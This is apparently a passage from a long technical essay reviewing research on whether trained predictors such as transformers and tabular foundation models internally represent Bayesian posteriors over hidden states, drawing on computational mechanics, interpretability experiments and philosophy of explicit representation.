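In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this intuition natural but not formal. They replace it with an argument from computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on how far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted. This argument gives the best reason to expect a posterior inside a predictor, and researchers can use it to work out what such a posterior would look like and check for it.

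### Pasts that lead to different futures

Computational mechanics puts two past sequences in the same group if every possible continuation is as likely after one as after the other. A predictor can treat pasts in the same group alike without losing accuracy, but if it treats pasts from different groups alike, at least one of its forecasts will be wrong. A perfect predictor must therefore keep enough information about the past to identify its group.

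The link to Bayes' rule is easiest to see when a hidden Markov model produces the data. For each symbol x, let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in hidden state i, emits x and moves to state j. Let η be the observer's belief state, written as a row of probabilities. When x arrives, the forward algorithm gives the new belief

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

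where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator. It equals the probability that the observer gave to x just before seeing it.

*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) works through a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Its hidden states can be called "zero", "one" and "random", after the symbol that comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, the process cannot have been in "zero". If it was in "one", it always emits a 1 and moves to "random", which receives a weight of 1/3. If it was in "random", it emits a 1 half the time and moves to "zero", which receives 1/6. In the order "zero", "one", "random", the weights are (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by their sum of 1/2 gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a second 1 follows, only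 "random" could have emitted it, so the process is now in "zero" and the observer knows the state from then on.

Three of the histories in this process lead to the same forecast for the next symbol.

| Symbols so far | Belief (zero, one, random) | Next symbol is 1 | Symbol after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

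As with the two records of coin tosses, an observer who kept only the forecast would soon make mistakes. The process generates the sequence with three hidden states, but a perfect observer needs seven different beliefs to predict it.

To get from groups of pasts to a posterior takes one more step. After a past with belief η, the probability that the next k symbols are x₁, x₂, …, x_k is

ηT(x₁)T(x₂)…T(x_k)1

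The forecast of any continuation is a weighted sum of the entries of the belief η, so anyone who has η can calculate it. If the generator has no redundant states, the forecasts also determine η, because any two different beliefs give different forecasts for some continuation. So a system that could forecast the entire future would have all the information in the posterior, even if it had never been given a description of the hidden states.

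Real predictors are trained only to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues argue that a difference between two beliefs that doesn't affect the next forecast will still affect a later one, and that a network that has discarded this difference cannot recover it. For recurrent networks such as the LSTM, they derive this from a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield. If such a network predicts every next symbol as well as possible, its memory must contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. The result does not apply directly to transformers because they can look back at earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the information lies somewhere across the layers at each position.

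### A fractal in the activations

They tested the hypothesis on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its state with probability 0.85, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. A belief about the state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. After one A, the probability of state A is 0.85. After A and then B it is 0.36, and after A, A and B it is 0.54. Longer histories produce new points. Each symbol maps the whole triangle into a distorted copy of itself, and repeating these maps arranges the points in a fractal.

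Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in windows of ten. They then ran it on every possible sequence and recorded the residual stream, the running total of 64 numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output. With linear regression they fitted a map

b ≈ Wa + c

from the 64 activations a in the last layer to the three exact posterior probabilities b. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

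A regression with 64 inputs might find the fractal in almost any data, so the experiment included several controls. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences left the target fractal unchanged, but the regression then sent every point to the center of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, and the regression error fell along with the prediction loss.

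These controls show that the posterior over the three states is decodable, but not that the network has anything beyond its next forecast, because in Mess3 the two are interchangeable. The probability that the next symbol is A is 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of state A, and the same holds for B and C. Any network that forecasts Mess3 well therefore outputs a shifted and rescaled version of the posterior. The linear format is still a finding, because the last step of a transformer works with log probabilities and does not require the layer before it to represent the probabilities themselves linearly.

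In a second process, Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR), different posteriors can give the same next-bit forecast. RRXOR emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. An observer who knows where the cycle stands and has just seen the first bit must forecast 50% for the second, whether the first was 0 or 1. The first bit affects only the third. The process has five hidden states and 36 possible posteriors over them, many of which share a next-bit forecast.

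If the network kept only its next-symbol forecast, histories with equal forecasts should have similar activations. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of histories in the fitted activations with the exact distances between their true beliefs and between their next-symbol forecasts. The belief distances accounted for 95% of the variance in the activation distances, and the forecast distances for only 31%. The network evidently distinguishes histories that have the same next-symbol forecast.

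However, the regression failed on each layer alone and succeeded only when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers into one long vector. They explain that beliefs with the same forecast can merge before the output, where the difference no longer matters. That accounts for the failure at the last layer, but less well for the failures at the middle layers. No component of a transformer reads all the layers at once, so the result shows that the information is spread over the computation but leaves open whether the network ever has the posterior in a form that a later step could use. A longer vector also gives a regression more room to fit by accident, and the shuffling and held-out tests they describe are for Mess3.

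Good prediction doesn't require the linear format either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand in 2024. It predicts RRXOR perfectly, but its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction alone therefore does not explain the linear maps, and part of the explanation must lie in how gradient descent finds solutions.

### How a transformer approximates the update

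The update rule needs the previous belief to compute the next one, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead. Attention, the step that brings in information from earlier positions, adds a separate correction for each symbol seen so far:

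r = π + Σ_s [Pr(S_d | z_s) − π]

Here π is the belief before seeing any symbols, S_d is the hidden state at the current position d, and z_s is the symbol at position s. Each correction is what an observer would conclude from z_s alone, given its distance from d.

One of their networks learned a version of Mess3 that stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the matching symbol with probability 0.6. Each step of distance multiplies a correction by 0.55, and the attention weights shrank at about that rate. After one A, the formula gives state A a probability of 0.60, which is exact. After two A's it gives 0.75 instead of the exact 0.73, and after a long run of A's it gives 0.93 instead of 0.82. These probabilities are too high because the formula counts every A as new evidence, although consecutive A's partly repeat the same information.

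After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched this approximate belief. The next component, an MLP that works on each position separately, then reshaped the fractal to nearly match the exact belief. Reading the hidden state from the middle of the network would give overconfident answers, even though the output is well calibrated. For the version of Mess3 in the 2024 experiment, the formula also gives state A an impossible "probability" of 1.29 after two A's. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations deviated more from the formula when the symbols were more informative.

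Two details make their account more convincing than a good fit alone would. They found both fractals with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which activations vary most and uses no information about the true beliefs. The theory also correctly predicted that, for some processes, a network with one attention head would do badly and one with two heads would recover. If a process leaves its state so readily that an A makes state A less likely one step later, some corrections must be negative, but attention weights cannot be.

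### Several hidden facts at once

A realistic observer must track many hidden facts, and the size of a joint posterior grows exponentially with their number. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five small, parallel hidden processes. Each of the 432 combinations of their outputs had its own code number, so nothing in the data revealed that there were five processes. A joint belief over the processes varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only 10 dimensions and lose no information as long as each observed symbol leaves the processes independent.

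The networks learned the separate beliefs. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, where a joint belief would have needed 135, and the parts for different processes lay nearly at right angles to each other. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint belief, also learned the separate ones.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and separate beliefs no longer contain everything that helps prediction. The networks still settled at about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded if the noise was heavy but stayed there until the end of training if it was light. So a trained network may well have a posterior that leaves out the connections between hidden facts, if leaving them out makes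 its predictions only slightly worse. As in Mess3, each of the five beliefs is interchangeable with a forecast of that process's next output, so this experiment can't show which of the two the network represents.

Ray and colleagues removed that limitation by drawing each sequence from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings but the same three symbols. An observer therefore had to infer both which process produced the sequence and that process's current state. This belief has five dimensions, while the next-symbol forecast has only two. A linear map recovered the five-dimensional belief from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985 on held-out sequences. The researchers mainly used activations after the third of four layers, so this is better evidence than RRXOR for a posterior at one point in the network. For an untrained network the R² was 0.45, so even random weights preserve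 a good deal of information about the input.

Ray and colleagues add that a network could output the correct next-symbol forecasts without this geometry. It could also encode the same information differently, for example by storing the probability of each source apart from the beliefs about the states. The linear pattern appeared most cleanly when training started from small weights.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to agents that react to each other. Linear maps recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, and replacing one belief with another changed the forecasts almost as Bayes' rule requires, though not for every process tested. In the paper's example, an observer who sees both agents' actions needs 8 dimensions, while one who sees only one agent's actions needs about 22, because the beliefs about the two agents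 can no longer be represented separately. The trained networks also used more dimensions when the data omitted one agent's actions, 27 on average compared with 16. The less a predictor observes, the less likely a single hidden fact is to have its own subspace, which is discouraging for a case like the vault, where the camera shows only part of what goes on.

### What competent behavior implies

Another group of results starts from competent behavior and makes no assumptions about the network. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision. The payoff depends on the environment, which the decision does not alter. A causal Bayes net describes the environment. Its arrows stand for causes, so it also gives the probabilities that would hold if someone intervened. The agent must choose well under a very wide range of interventions,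 including random mixtures, and receives a description of each one.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such problems, an optimal agent's choices determine the entire causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its shortfall, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links.

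An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing a hidden answer, which is "yes" with unknown probability p. An experimenter forces the answer to "no" with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The probability of "yes" is then (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes when that probability equals 1/2. If the agent changes its guess at q = 1/3, p must be 3/4. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole net.

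Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the interventions with goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. A goal of depth n is a list of n things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

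|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to have the agent bet on whether, over many tries of the action, the given next state will follow at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one bet, and the value of k at which it switches bets shows roughly how often it should expect the transition.

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. For P = 0.01 the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent by this standard and have no useful estimate of how likely a rare event is. The method did better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered probabilities that were accurate on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

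Richens and colleagues recover the world model by querying the agent's behavior, without looking at its activations. The behavior comes from the activations, so the information must pass through the network in some form. But the proof also applies to a giant table that lists an action for every history and goal, and few people would say the table contains an explicit model. They say that their theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. The result also depends on long-term goals, since a second theorem shows that the behavior of an agent that is optimal only for goals due immediately after its first action need not reveal anything about the environment's transition probabilities.

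The 2025 theorem also assumes that nothing in the environment is hidden, so it has little bearing on latent variables. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The extension yields probabilities for hidden states, as the argument requires, but the goals in its proof refer to the true hidden states. The agent may be unable to see those states, so it can reach a goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. By this reasoning, an agent selected for keeping the diamond in the vault would have to learn how its actions affect the diamond, while an agent selected for producing good footage would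 not.

### How much the argument requires

The argument from computational mechanics concerns perfect prediction over a long future, but training rewards only part of that. Suppose a hidden fact affects one forecast in a million, and knowing it would turn a forecast of 50% into certainty. A network that doesn't use it loses 0.69 nats on that forecast, or 0.0000007 nats per forecast on average, which is far less than the remaining error of even the most accurate networks described so far. Training also scores no forecasts past the end of the training window. In the Mess3 experiment, nothing the network computed at the tenth symbol could improve a later forecast. A network may still compute the full belief there because it applies the same weights at every position, rather than because prediction requires it.

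Even a perfect predictor needs only the information that affects its forecasts, so it can discard facts that the observations have already settled. If the camera in the vault shows a thief in red gloves, who then leaves and never affects the footage again, the posterior still puts all its probability on red, but the predictor no longer needs the color. Prediction also doesn't determine which hidden states are the real ones, since infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same data, as the urn and the coin do. It determines only a belief over the states of the simplest generator, and these need not correspond to anything that people would ask about.

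A more practical difficulty is that the researchers knew the true process before they looked for beliefs about it. To fit the map from activations to beliefs, Shai and colleagues calculated the exact posterior for every sequence from matrices they had written themselves. Piotrowski and colleagues did not fit a map, but they recognized the fractal in their principal components because they had already drawn it. Nobody has such matrices for ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language, or even a board game, the belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in a compressed form that their theory does not yet describe. Ehrlich and colleagues call finding beliefs without known answers the "pivotal next step". Overseers who used regression to look for the diamond would likewise lack the correct answers for videos in which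 someone has fooled the camera.

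## The view that a predictor can skip the hidden fact

Training scores only a predictor's answers. In the belief-state experiments, a network had to forecast one symbol after another, so a summary of the past stayed useful. Many amortized predictors instead receive a set of examples and a query, and give one answer. A conclusion about the hidden fact would be useful only for that answer, and if the network can find the answer from the examples in an easier way, training rewards that just as much.

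### Two ways to fit a line

Suppose that y = wx, that the slope w is hidden, and that a network sees three examples: (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Parametric prediction infers the slope and then applies it. Least squares gives

ŵ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ² = (2 + 8 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 2

so the answer to any query x is 2x. Example-comparing prediction, which statisticians call kernel regression, averages the labels of the examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the query:

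ŷ(x) = Σ K(xᵢ, x) yᵢ / Σ K(xᵢ, x)

Here K measures similarity, for instance as exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2). For x = 1, the similarities to the three examples are 1, 0.61 and 0.14. Dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the weighted average of the labels is 3.0.

| Query | Infer the slope and multiply | Average the labels | Average divided by query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
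| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Kernel regression makes a fresh comparison for each query and never computes the slope. As the last column shows, its answers imply different slopes. With a hundred examples between 1 and 3 and a narrower K, the two methods would give nearly the same answers to queries in that range, so training there would hardly favor either. Their answers would still differ greatly at 6, because an average can't exceed the largest label.

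Transformers are well suited to comparing examples. An attention step scores the examples against the query, converts the scores to weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the vectors at the examples' positions. If those vectors hold the labels, this is kernel regression in a single step. The hidden fact can also be much harder to work out than the answer. For instance, many different causal graphs could have produced the same TabPFN training table. A network with a fixed number of layers can find rows that resemble the query even though it can't check every graph.

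Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained transformers on sequences from about 12,000 hidden Markov models assembled from shared parts, and compared their forecasts with exact Bayesian ones. The forecasts were almost exact for the first few symbols, got worse while many of the Markov models were still plausible, and improved again as more evidence ruled models out. Larger networks had smaller errors, but this temporary rise in error appeared at every size, and extra training on short sequences did not remove it. Gagnon and colleagues suspect that the early accuracy comes from memorized statistics, which stop working once there are too many possible sequences to memorize. That would be a shortcut of the kind this view predicts, although a network that tracked an approximate posterior would probably also do worst where the posterior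 is most spread out.

A network that works by comparing a query with stored examples computes an answer only once it has the query. *Iterative Amortized Inference*, by Mittal and colleagues, counts whatever an amortized model computes without the query as inference and the rest as prediction. By that convention, kernel regression does no inference, because it only stores the examples until a query arrives. If the vault predictor worked like this, it would compute something about the diamond only when the requested footage depended on the diamond. A reporter that read the activations during any other forecast would find nothing about the diamond to translate.

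### A network that has to summarize

An earlier paper from the same group, *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024), tested whether such shortcuts explain why transformers do badly on unfamiliar inputs. It compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer, where the query can attend to every example, with a two-part network. In the second design, a four-layer transformer compresses the examples into one fixed-size vector. A separate prediction network, either another transformer or an MLP, receives only this vector and the query, so it cannot compare the query with individual examples. The researchers matched the models' parameter counts, trained them on prediction error alone, and gave them 16 to 128 examples per problem on most tasks.

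The regression tasks included straight lines, sums of three sine waves with unknown amplitudes, small neural networks with unknown weights, and the voltage of a simulated neuron with two unknown properties. Two other tasks involved classification. Three further tasks each had a hidden fact with several parts: the rule behind a visual puzzle from an IQ test (Raven's Progressive Matrices), the rules by which potions transform stones in the game Alchemy, and the set of genes that biologists had targeted in real cells.

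Mittal and colleagues then ran tests on data that differed from the training data. For the synthetic regression and classification tasks, they drew queries from a distribution three times as wide. For the puzzles, Alchemy, and the genes, they used combinations of parts that had never occurred together in training. In Alchemy, for example, they held back 100,000 of the 167,424 possible sets of rules.

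They expected the bottleneck to help wherever a few numbers could describe the hidden fact, but it made little difference. On familiar data, every model was accurate, and the ordinary transformer was slightly ahead. On the shifted regression queries, every model did much worse, though the ordinary transformer did slightly less badly. On the other shifted tests, all the models performed fairly well, with little difference between them.

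The bottleneck did capture the hidden fact on most tasks. A linear probe could read the true latent variable from the vector, although the network had not been trained to encode it there. The probe did worse on nonlinear regression and classification, where the examples leave more doubt about the answer. Explicitly training the vector to predict the true latent variable helped slightly on the visual puzzles and not at all on the other tasks.

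The prediction network was the problem. Mittal and colleagues replaced it with the true prediction function, which for straight lines turns the vector into a slope and multiplies it by x. The model then did far better on the shifted tests and solved most of the tasks. So a network can hold the correct slope of 2 and still give the wrong answer at x = 6, because it has learned to multiply only over the range it saw in training. The model still did poorly at regression on small neural networks, even with the true function. They suspect that the weights of those networks are too hard to infer from examples, and that a shortcut works better because it doesn't need them.

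These results don't reveal whether the ordinary transformer infers the latent variable, since a model that does so explicitly performs about the same. The more direct evidence comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a projection to find activations that can be swapped between runs. Mittal and colleagues describe using it on Alchemy, whose hidden rules have three components. They ran the model on two sets of examples that differed in one component, copied a ten-dimensional part of the activations from one run to the other, and checked whether the answers became those that the new component implied. Because some answers are the same under either set of rules, they reported

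(A − B) / (1 − B)

where A is the accuracy after the swap and B is the accuracy with no swap. If 60% of the answers would be right anyway and the swap raises this to 90%, the score is 0.75. The swaps worked in the bottleneck, but the search found none that worked in the ordinary transformer.

### Votes and class averages

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found more positive evidence of prediction by comparing examples. They looked for simple rules that reproduce the answers of three tabular predictors on 49 classification datasets. For the second version of TabPFN, the rule is a vote. At one late layer, each query attends mainly to a handful of labeled rows, and the average of those rows' labels, weighted by attention, correlates at 0.89 with the model's probabilities. The vote is right 80.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the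 full model. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention at that layer uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. A vote was also the best simple description of a model called Mitra, though it did not meet their standard for a faithful rule.

The third model, TabICLv2, has no layer with such sharp attention. Its answers follow a different rule, which averages the internal representations of the examples in each class and assigns the query to the class with the nearest average. This rule is 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the model itself. Applying the vote to TabICLv2 lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, and applying class averages to TabPFN lowers it by 33, so models with nearly the same accuracy can reach their answers in different ways. Class averages are closer to a summary than votes are, because one can compute them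 before choosing the query's class, but they summarize the table rather than the causal graph that might have generated it.

Biloš and colleagues also used these rules to attack the models. Flipping the labels of the most central examples lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 3.7 points, a larger drop than in a conventional neural network fitted to the same corrupted data. It also lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by 3.3 points, so the attack supports the idea that both models rely on similarity but doesn't distinguish voting from class averages.

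Neither rule contains the hidden graph, but this is only limited evidence that predictors skip it. Biloš and colleagues write that their rules "are not claims about internal computation". The vote describes how TabPFN combines labels once it has the attention weights, but not how it computes those weights. Distances between the representations one layer earlier account for only about half of the variation in attention. Even when a model is designed to answer by a transparent weighted average, as in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), the weights depend on learned representations.

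Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that such a rule amounts to kernel regression with an unexplained K. In the three-point example, a very narrow K gives an answer near 2 for the query x = 1, and a very wide K gives an answer near 4. The right width depends on how quickly the underlying function varies, which is itself a hidden fact about the dataset.

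Sharma and colleagues tested for such a fact by giving seven PFNs, including TabPFN, examples from sine waves of unknown frequency. A linear probe recovered the frequency with an R² of at least 0.95. In four of the networks, patching a few directions related to frequency changed the forecasts much more than patching random ones. One of the four was a small network trained only on data from decision trees, which contained no waves. In that network, patching 16 frequency-related directions had 0.68 of the effect of patching all 192, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions. A predictor may therefore compare examples without inferring the function behind them, but still infer how smooth that function is to compare them well.

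Some tabular predictors also seem to use the parametric method. In *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects*, Aßmann gave a model called ConTextTab points in a plane, divided into two classes by a straight boundary, and used patching to trace the boundary's direction and position to a single step in the first layer. Later layers computed which side of the boundary the query was on, with the last three of twelve layers carrying 0.588 of the causal weight. According to the skipping view, a network has little reason to learn this procedure, although a straight boundary in two dimensions is about the easiest hidden fact one could choose.

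### What a failed search leaves open

The ordinary transformer may have encoded Alchemy's hidden rules even though the search failed to find them. Mittal and colleagues note that such a model can distribute a latent variable over many layers and token positions, as the RRXOR network spread its beliefs over layers. A search for ten dimensions at one location could miss a distributed encoding, and replacing only part of the encoding might leave the answer unchanged because the rest still holds the old value.

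Interventions can also fail because researchers chose the wrong directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least squares probes can read a quantity accurately yet find directions that have almost no effect on the output when changed. In the same networks, probes with a penalty on large weights, tuned for their effect on the output, found directions that did work. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence against a hidden variable if it relied on a simple probe. This matters less for Alchemy, because DAS trains directly on the success of the swap, and the successful probes in *Pretty Linear Liars* closely matched the directions DAS found.

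Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024) found latent variables in an ordinary transformer in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* They built regression problems by mixing six modules, and trained a probe to read the mixture from problems with familiar combinations. The probe also worked on combinations the transformer had never seen, but the transformer still answered those problems badly. It contained the hidden fact but could not use it properly, the same failure that Mittal and colleagues saw in the bottleneck model.

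Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, went further and successfully intervened on the activations. They trained ordinary transformers on linear regression problems with three possible sets of weights. For each set they computed a task vector, the average activation on problems with those weights minus the average over all problems. The activations on a new problem were close to a mixture of the three task vectors, in proportions that tracked the posterior probabilities of the three sets. When they set the proportions themselves, the error between the network's outputs and the answers those proportions implied fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

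This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can contain and use a posterior, though this one had only three possibilities to weigh. When Yan and colleagues added many rarer sets of weights, the networks developed a method that also worked on sets they had not trained on. This method used a separate part of the activation space that holds statistics of the examples. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated 84% of what the network gained from the examples on the three main problems and did no harm on new ones. Removing the part that holds the statistics eliminated 85% of the gain on new problems and 3% on the main ones. So the same network can hold a posterior over familiar answers and use the other method when none of them fits.

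A task vector that steers a network need not contain the weights either. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that it acts as one artificial example blended from the real ones. Blending the three points equally gives (2, 4), which is enough to fix the slope of a line through the origin, though one example would not be enough with two inputs and two unknown weights. Dong and colleagues devised mappings that a predictor limited to one such example provably can't learn, and found that task vectors failed on them in real language models. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector from a small transformer trained on linear regression gave predictions with a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing. The vector evidently carries a lot of information about the weights, but perhaps not all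 of it.

### When comparing examples is exact inference

The contrast between inferring and comparing is also less sharp than the three-point example suggests. The least-squares answer can be written in two ways:

ŷ(x) = (Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²) x = Σ (xᵢx / Σ xⱼ²) yᵢ

The left-hand version computes the slope and multiplies it by the query. The right-hand version multiplies each example by the query and uses the result to weight that example's label. For x = 6, the weights are 6/14, 12/14 and 18/14, and the weighted sum of the labels is 12. Because the weights add up to more than one, a prediction made this way can exceed the largest label.

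The same holds for Bayesian inference. If the slope has the prior N(0, 1) and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the 14 in the denominators becomes 15, and both versions give 11.2, the exact mean of the posterior predictive. A network that uses the right-hand version outputs this mean without computing a slope.

Matching a network's answers to the formula can't show which version the network uses. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained a transformer with a simplified form of attention that doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The transformer's final value for the query had a correlation of 0.995 with the least-squares formula. But the fitted term contains the slope already multiplied by the query's distance from the average input, so the match confirms the answer without showing the order of the steps.

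For some priors, no short list of weights exists to infer. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, defined by how strongly the values at any two inputs go together. If K gives that strength and the noise has variance σ², the exact mean forecast is

m(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with α = (𝐊 + σ²I)⁻¹y

where 𝐊 is the matrix of similarities between the examples and y is the list of their labels. This is comparison with stored examples, corrected for the ways in which the examples resemble one another. If an example appears twice, a plain weighted average counts it twice, while the coefficients α allow for the repetition. Sharma and colleagues cite two constructions from 2026 showing that transformers can carry out this calculation when they are given K. For such a prior, attention over the examples can be exact Bayesian inference, and a search for a small hidden vector would be looking for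 something the calculation doesn't need.

Even so, the coefficients α don't depend on the query, and a network could compute them in advance. Together with the examples, they determine the mean forecast for every query. By the convention in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, they would count as inferred, although they don't correspond to anything a person would consider the fact behind the data.

### Reasoning as un-amortized inference

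A predictor that skips the hidden fact in a single pass might still work it out if it has more time. Adam Shai, the first author of the 2024 belief-state experiments, has conjectured informally that step-by-step reasoning is a kind of "un-amortization", though he was unsure whether this was a proper use of the term. On this view, training on questions and answers alone teaches a model a shortcut, with the computation done in advance. A model that reasons before it answers does more computation when the question arrives and writes out the steps that the shortcut skips. Given the three points, it could write that the slope is 28/14 = 2 and then multiply by 6. The slope would then appear in the text whether or not a direct answer would have involved it.

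Gagnon and colleagues tried something similar without written reasoning. They trained an additional network to sample vectors that stand in for the hidden Markov model behind a sequence, made a forecast from each sample, and averaged the forecasts. For a transformer with 1.1 million parameters, this brought the forecasts closer to the Bayesian ones, and drawing more samples brought them closer still. For the largest transformer they tested, the averaged forecasts were worse than the ordinary single-pass forecasts, however many samples they drew. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that the larger model's shortcut was already good and that engineering problems may also have contributed.

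The conjecture also assumes that the written steps include whatever the shortcut relied on. But on the involution task, GPT-4o's written steps left out the rule that its direct forecasts reflected.

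## The view that explicitness depends on the reader

Shai and colleagues recovered the RRXOR beliefs only when they read all the layers at once, and Mittal and colleagues could not find Alchemy's rules in ten-dimensional pieces of an ordinary transformer. Both results depend on the search method as well as on the network. Some philosophers and machine-learning researchers think this dependence is unavoidable, because a fact is explicit in a network only relative to a particular reader and how much work that reader may do.

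### Activations add no information

Let z be the latent variable, c the observations and a the network's activations. Once training has fixed the weights, the activations are a function of the observations. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

I(z; a) ≤ I(z; c)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If every bias is equally likely at the start, ten tosses carry 1.23 bits about a coin's bias. The activations of a network that receives those tosses can't carry more than 1.23 bits about it, however large the network is. The number of heads alone carries all 1.23.

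The posterior is also a function of the observations, so anyone with enough computing power could calculate it from the raw tosses. In the vault, the predictor's inputs likewise carry at least as much information about the diamond as its activations do. If a system contained a fact whenever it carried information about that fact, the video file would also contain the fact that tampering occurred, and nobody would need to examine the predictor. A network can add computation that makes the information easier to read.

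### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what it takes for a mind to represent something. In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways a system can have information. Information is explicit if some physical structure in the system stands for it and the system can read that structure. It is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit. It is tacit if it is built into the way the system works. In an older example of Dennett's, people say that a chess program thinks it should bring its queen out early, although nothing in the program states that goal.

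A network that forecasts coin tosses by counting has all three kinds of information. After seven heads in ten tosses, the counts 7 and 10 are explicit. The forecast of 2/3 is implicit until the network works it out. The assumption that every bias was equally likely at the start is tacit, because it appears only as the numbers 1 and 2 in the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2). A network that expected most coins to be nearly fair might add 5 and 10 instead, and would forecast 0.6 from the same tosses. Neither network represents its prior as a curve over biases.

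The boundary between explicit and implicit is hard to draw. The numeral "5" and the expression "the cube root of 125" both refer to the number five, but a reader who hasn't memorized the cubes has to calculate the second. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, concluded that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". Kirsh counts a symbol as fully explicit if the system can read it in constant time, meaning that the work does not grow with the size of the problem. This standard suits a transformer, because its later layers have a fixed number of steps in which to use what the earlier ones computed.

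Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, contrasts this account with Jerry Fodor's view that a representation is explicit because of its own structure, as a written word is, whether or not anyone can read it. Steiner thinks Fodor's requirements are too strict for brains, where one neuron takes part in many representations. But he also thinks that Kirsh and others confuse whether information is present with whether it is accessible. On their account, information that the system could work out but hasn't would count as explicit, while information that one specialized part of the brain uses but no other part can reach would not. Steiner's own definition requires a distinct structure whose function at that moment is to carry the content. The structure may share neurons with other structures, but not all of its neurons with any single one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also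 seeks a middle position, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

### Usable information

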